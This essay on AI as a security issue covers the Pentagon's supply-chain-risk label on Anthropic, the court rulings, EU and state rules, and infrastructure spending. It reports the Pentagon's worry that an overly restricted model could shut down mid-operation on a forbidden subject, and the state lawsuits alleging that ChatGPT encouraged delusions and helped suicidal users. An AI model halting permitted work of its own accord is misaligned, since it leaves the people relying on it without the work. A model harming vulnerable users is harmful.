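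Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept the new term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump had already told the federal government to stop using them.

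Officials usually apply the "supply-chain risk" label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). But the Department of Defense applied it to Anthropic, an American company that wanted to restrict its own product.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that soldiers could die if a model stopped working during an operation because it reached a forbidden subject. Most people would also want elected governments, not software suppliers, to decide how an army may fight. Anthropic replied that AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, which is also an argument about military safety. It also feared that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, American agencies can buy data about people's movements without a warrant, and AI could assemble it into a detailed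 picture of someone's life. Permission for "any lawful use" would cover this unless a law forbade it.

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract reflected similar principles on surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, but the company accepted lawful use as the general standard. Because the Pentagon had another supplier, Anthropic's refusal could limit the military's use of Claude but not its use of AI overall.

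Courts have disagreed about whether Hegseth acted legally. He had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two places.

- On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains her distinction: the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but may not punish Anthropic by cutting it off from unrelated business.
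- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

Four days after losing in Washington, Amodei signed the accord at the White House. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Washington designation remains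 in effect for now.

Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memorandum is mainly about redefining the government's relationship with leading AI companies. Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which the law firm Crowell (2026) thought might radically change the American approach.

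This case supports the claim better than most because a defence establishment used a security argument to remove a limit, and two of three judges accepted the argument. It is weaker evidence about building AI, because Anthropic was already selling AI to the armed forces and objected to only two uses. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) also describes an administration that did not entirely agree about the company.

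### Product rules in Europe

The EU started from product safety, and its rules bind companies in a way the accord does not. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Most of the large American developers sell in Europe, so many of the accord's signatories already had legal duties that partly overlapped with it.

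These duties cover hacking and biological weapons, so a government can restrict AI that poses security risks without presenting it as a national-security threat. But because the AI Act excludes military AI, a European police force that uses AI to sort suspects has to follow rules that don't apply to an army using AI to choose targets.

Product rules can also be delayed. Duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. But technical standards weren't ready, companies complained about costs, and governments worried about European competitiveness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and lawmakers moved most of these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Competition weakened the limits here too, although the concern was mostly economic, not military.

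### State laws and lawsuits

American states have mostly presented AI as a danger to consumers and children. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and that, when people were considering suicide, it helped them toward it or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

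Plaintiffs don't need an intelligence agency's permission to bring such a case. Victims are identifiable, and a judge can order a company to pay or change its product. A family can sue over a death, but lawsuits work less well for catastrophes, because people who fear a future one have no injury to show a court, and no company could pay for the damage afterward.

States can also pass laws before anyone is hurt. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws, arguing that differing state rules would hold America back in the race with its adversaries. But he told his advisers to exempt child-safety laws when they proposed a federal law to override the states' rules. The exception suggests that the race with China is a harder argument to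 use against rules that protect children. It could also reflect how popular such laws are with voters in both parties.

### Building without a defence ministry

Companies have built most AI infrastructure mainly to sell cloud computing, advertising and AI subscriptions, not because of security policy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of that went on AI, but the total is about 30 times the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026.

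In the memorandum of June 2026, Trump told security agencies to adapt commercial AI and to close the gap between the models the public can use and those their own staff can use. The defence establishment often buys AI late. This fits Leicht's view that a government takeover would add little. Many of the same data centres would probably exist even if every official had described AI as a health hazard since 2021.

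Investment could also explain some of the pattern that people attribute to the security frame. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars wants to avoid rules that would delay its products, and talk of a race with China gives it a respectable argument against them. Governments also hesitate to restrain an industry that supports the stock market and much of economic growth. Limits on fossil fuels are weak for similar economic reasons.

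Framing AI as a security matter could still have marginal effects. It can get a data centre electricity sooner, as the Action Plan intended, or defeat a bill that would have required testing. It can also cost companies money, as happened to Nvidia with the H20 and Anthropic with the Pentagon. Comparing American policy on AI with policy on an equally profitable technology of no military interest would help to measure these effects, but it is hard to think of one that resembles AI closely enough.

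### What the dates can establish

The record disproves the strongest version of the claim. Biden's reporting requirement rested on a defence law, so security arguments don't always prevent limits. Companies were already investing heavily before the Action Plan, so they don't need a presidential declaration about dominance to build. The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, almost three years before the best-known warning, the commission's final report. The Paris School would expect that order.

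Dates are much less useful for showing that a frame changed a decision. American policy shifted sharply in January 2025, but the president, the party in power, and the president's advisers and donors changed at the same time as the language. Progress in AI also affects both language and policy, since a model that can find thousands of weaknesses in software gives officials reason to call it a security matter and to want access before release.

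The change from 90 days to 30 is better evidence, because it lets us compare two versions of the same order under the same president, less than a month apart. Trump gave China as his reason, and there was no new law or election between the two versions. But Sacks had reportedly led the opposition to the original draft, and companies had a commercial interest in a shorter wait. Trump may have rejected the longer period to help the companies and mentioned China because it sounded better.

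Private records could help to separate officials' motives from their justifications, but the Anthropic lawsuits show that this can be difficult even with records. Both courts had official memoranda and both sides' arguments when they considered whether officials had punished the company for its views on AI safety or had acted on a genuine fear about military operations. Lin found retaliation, but the majority in Washington rejected that claim.
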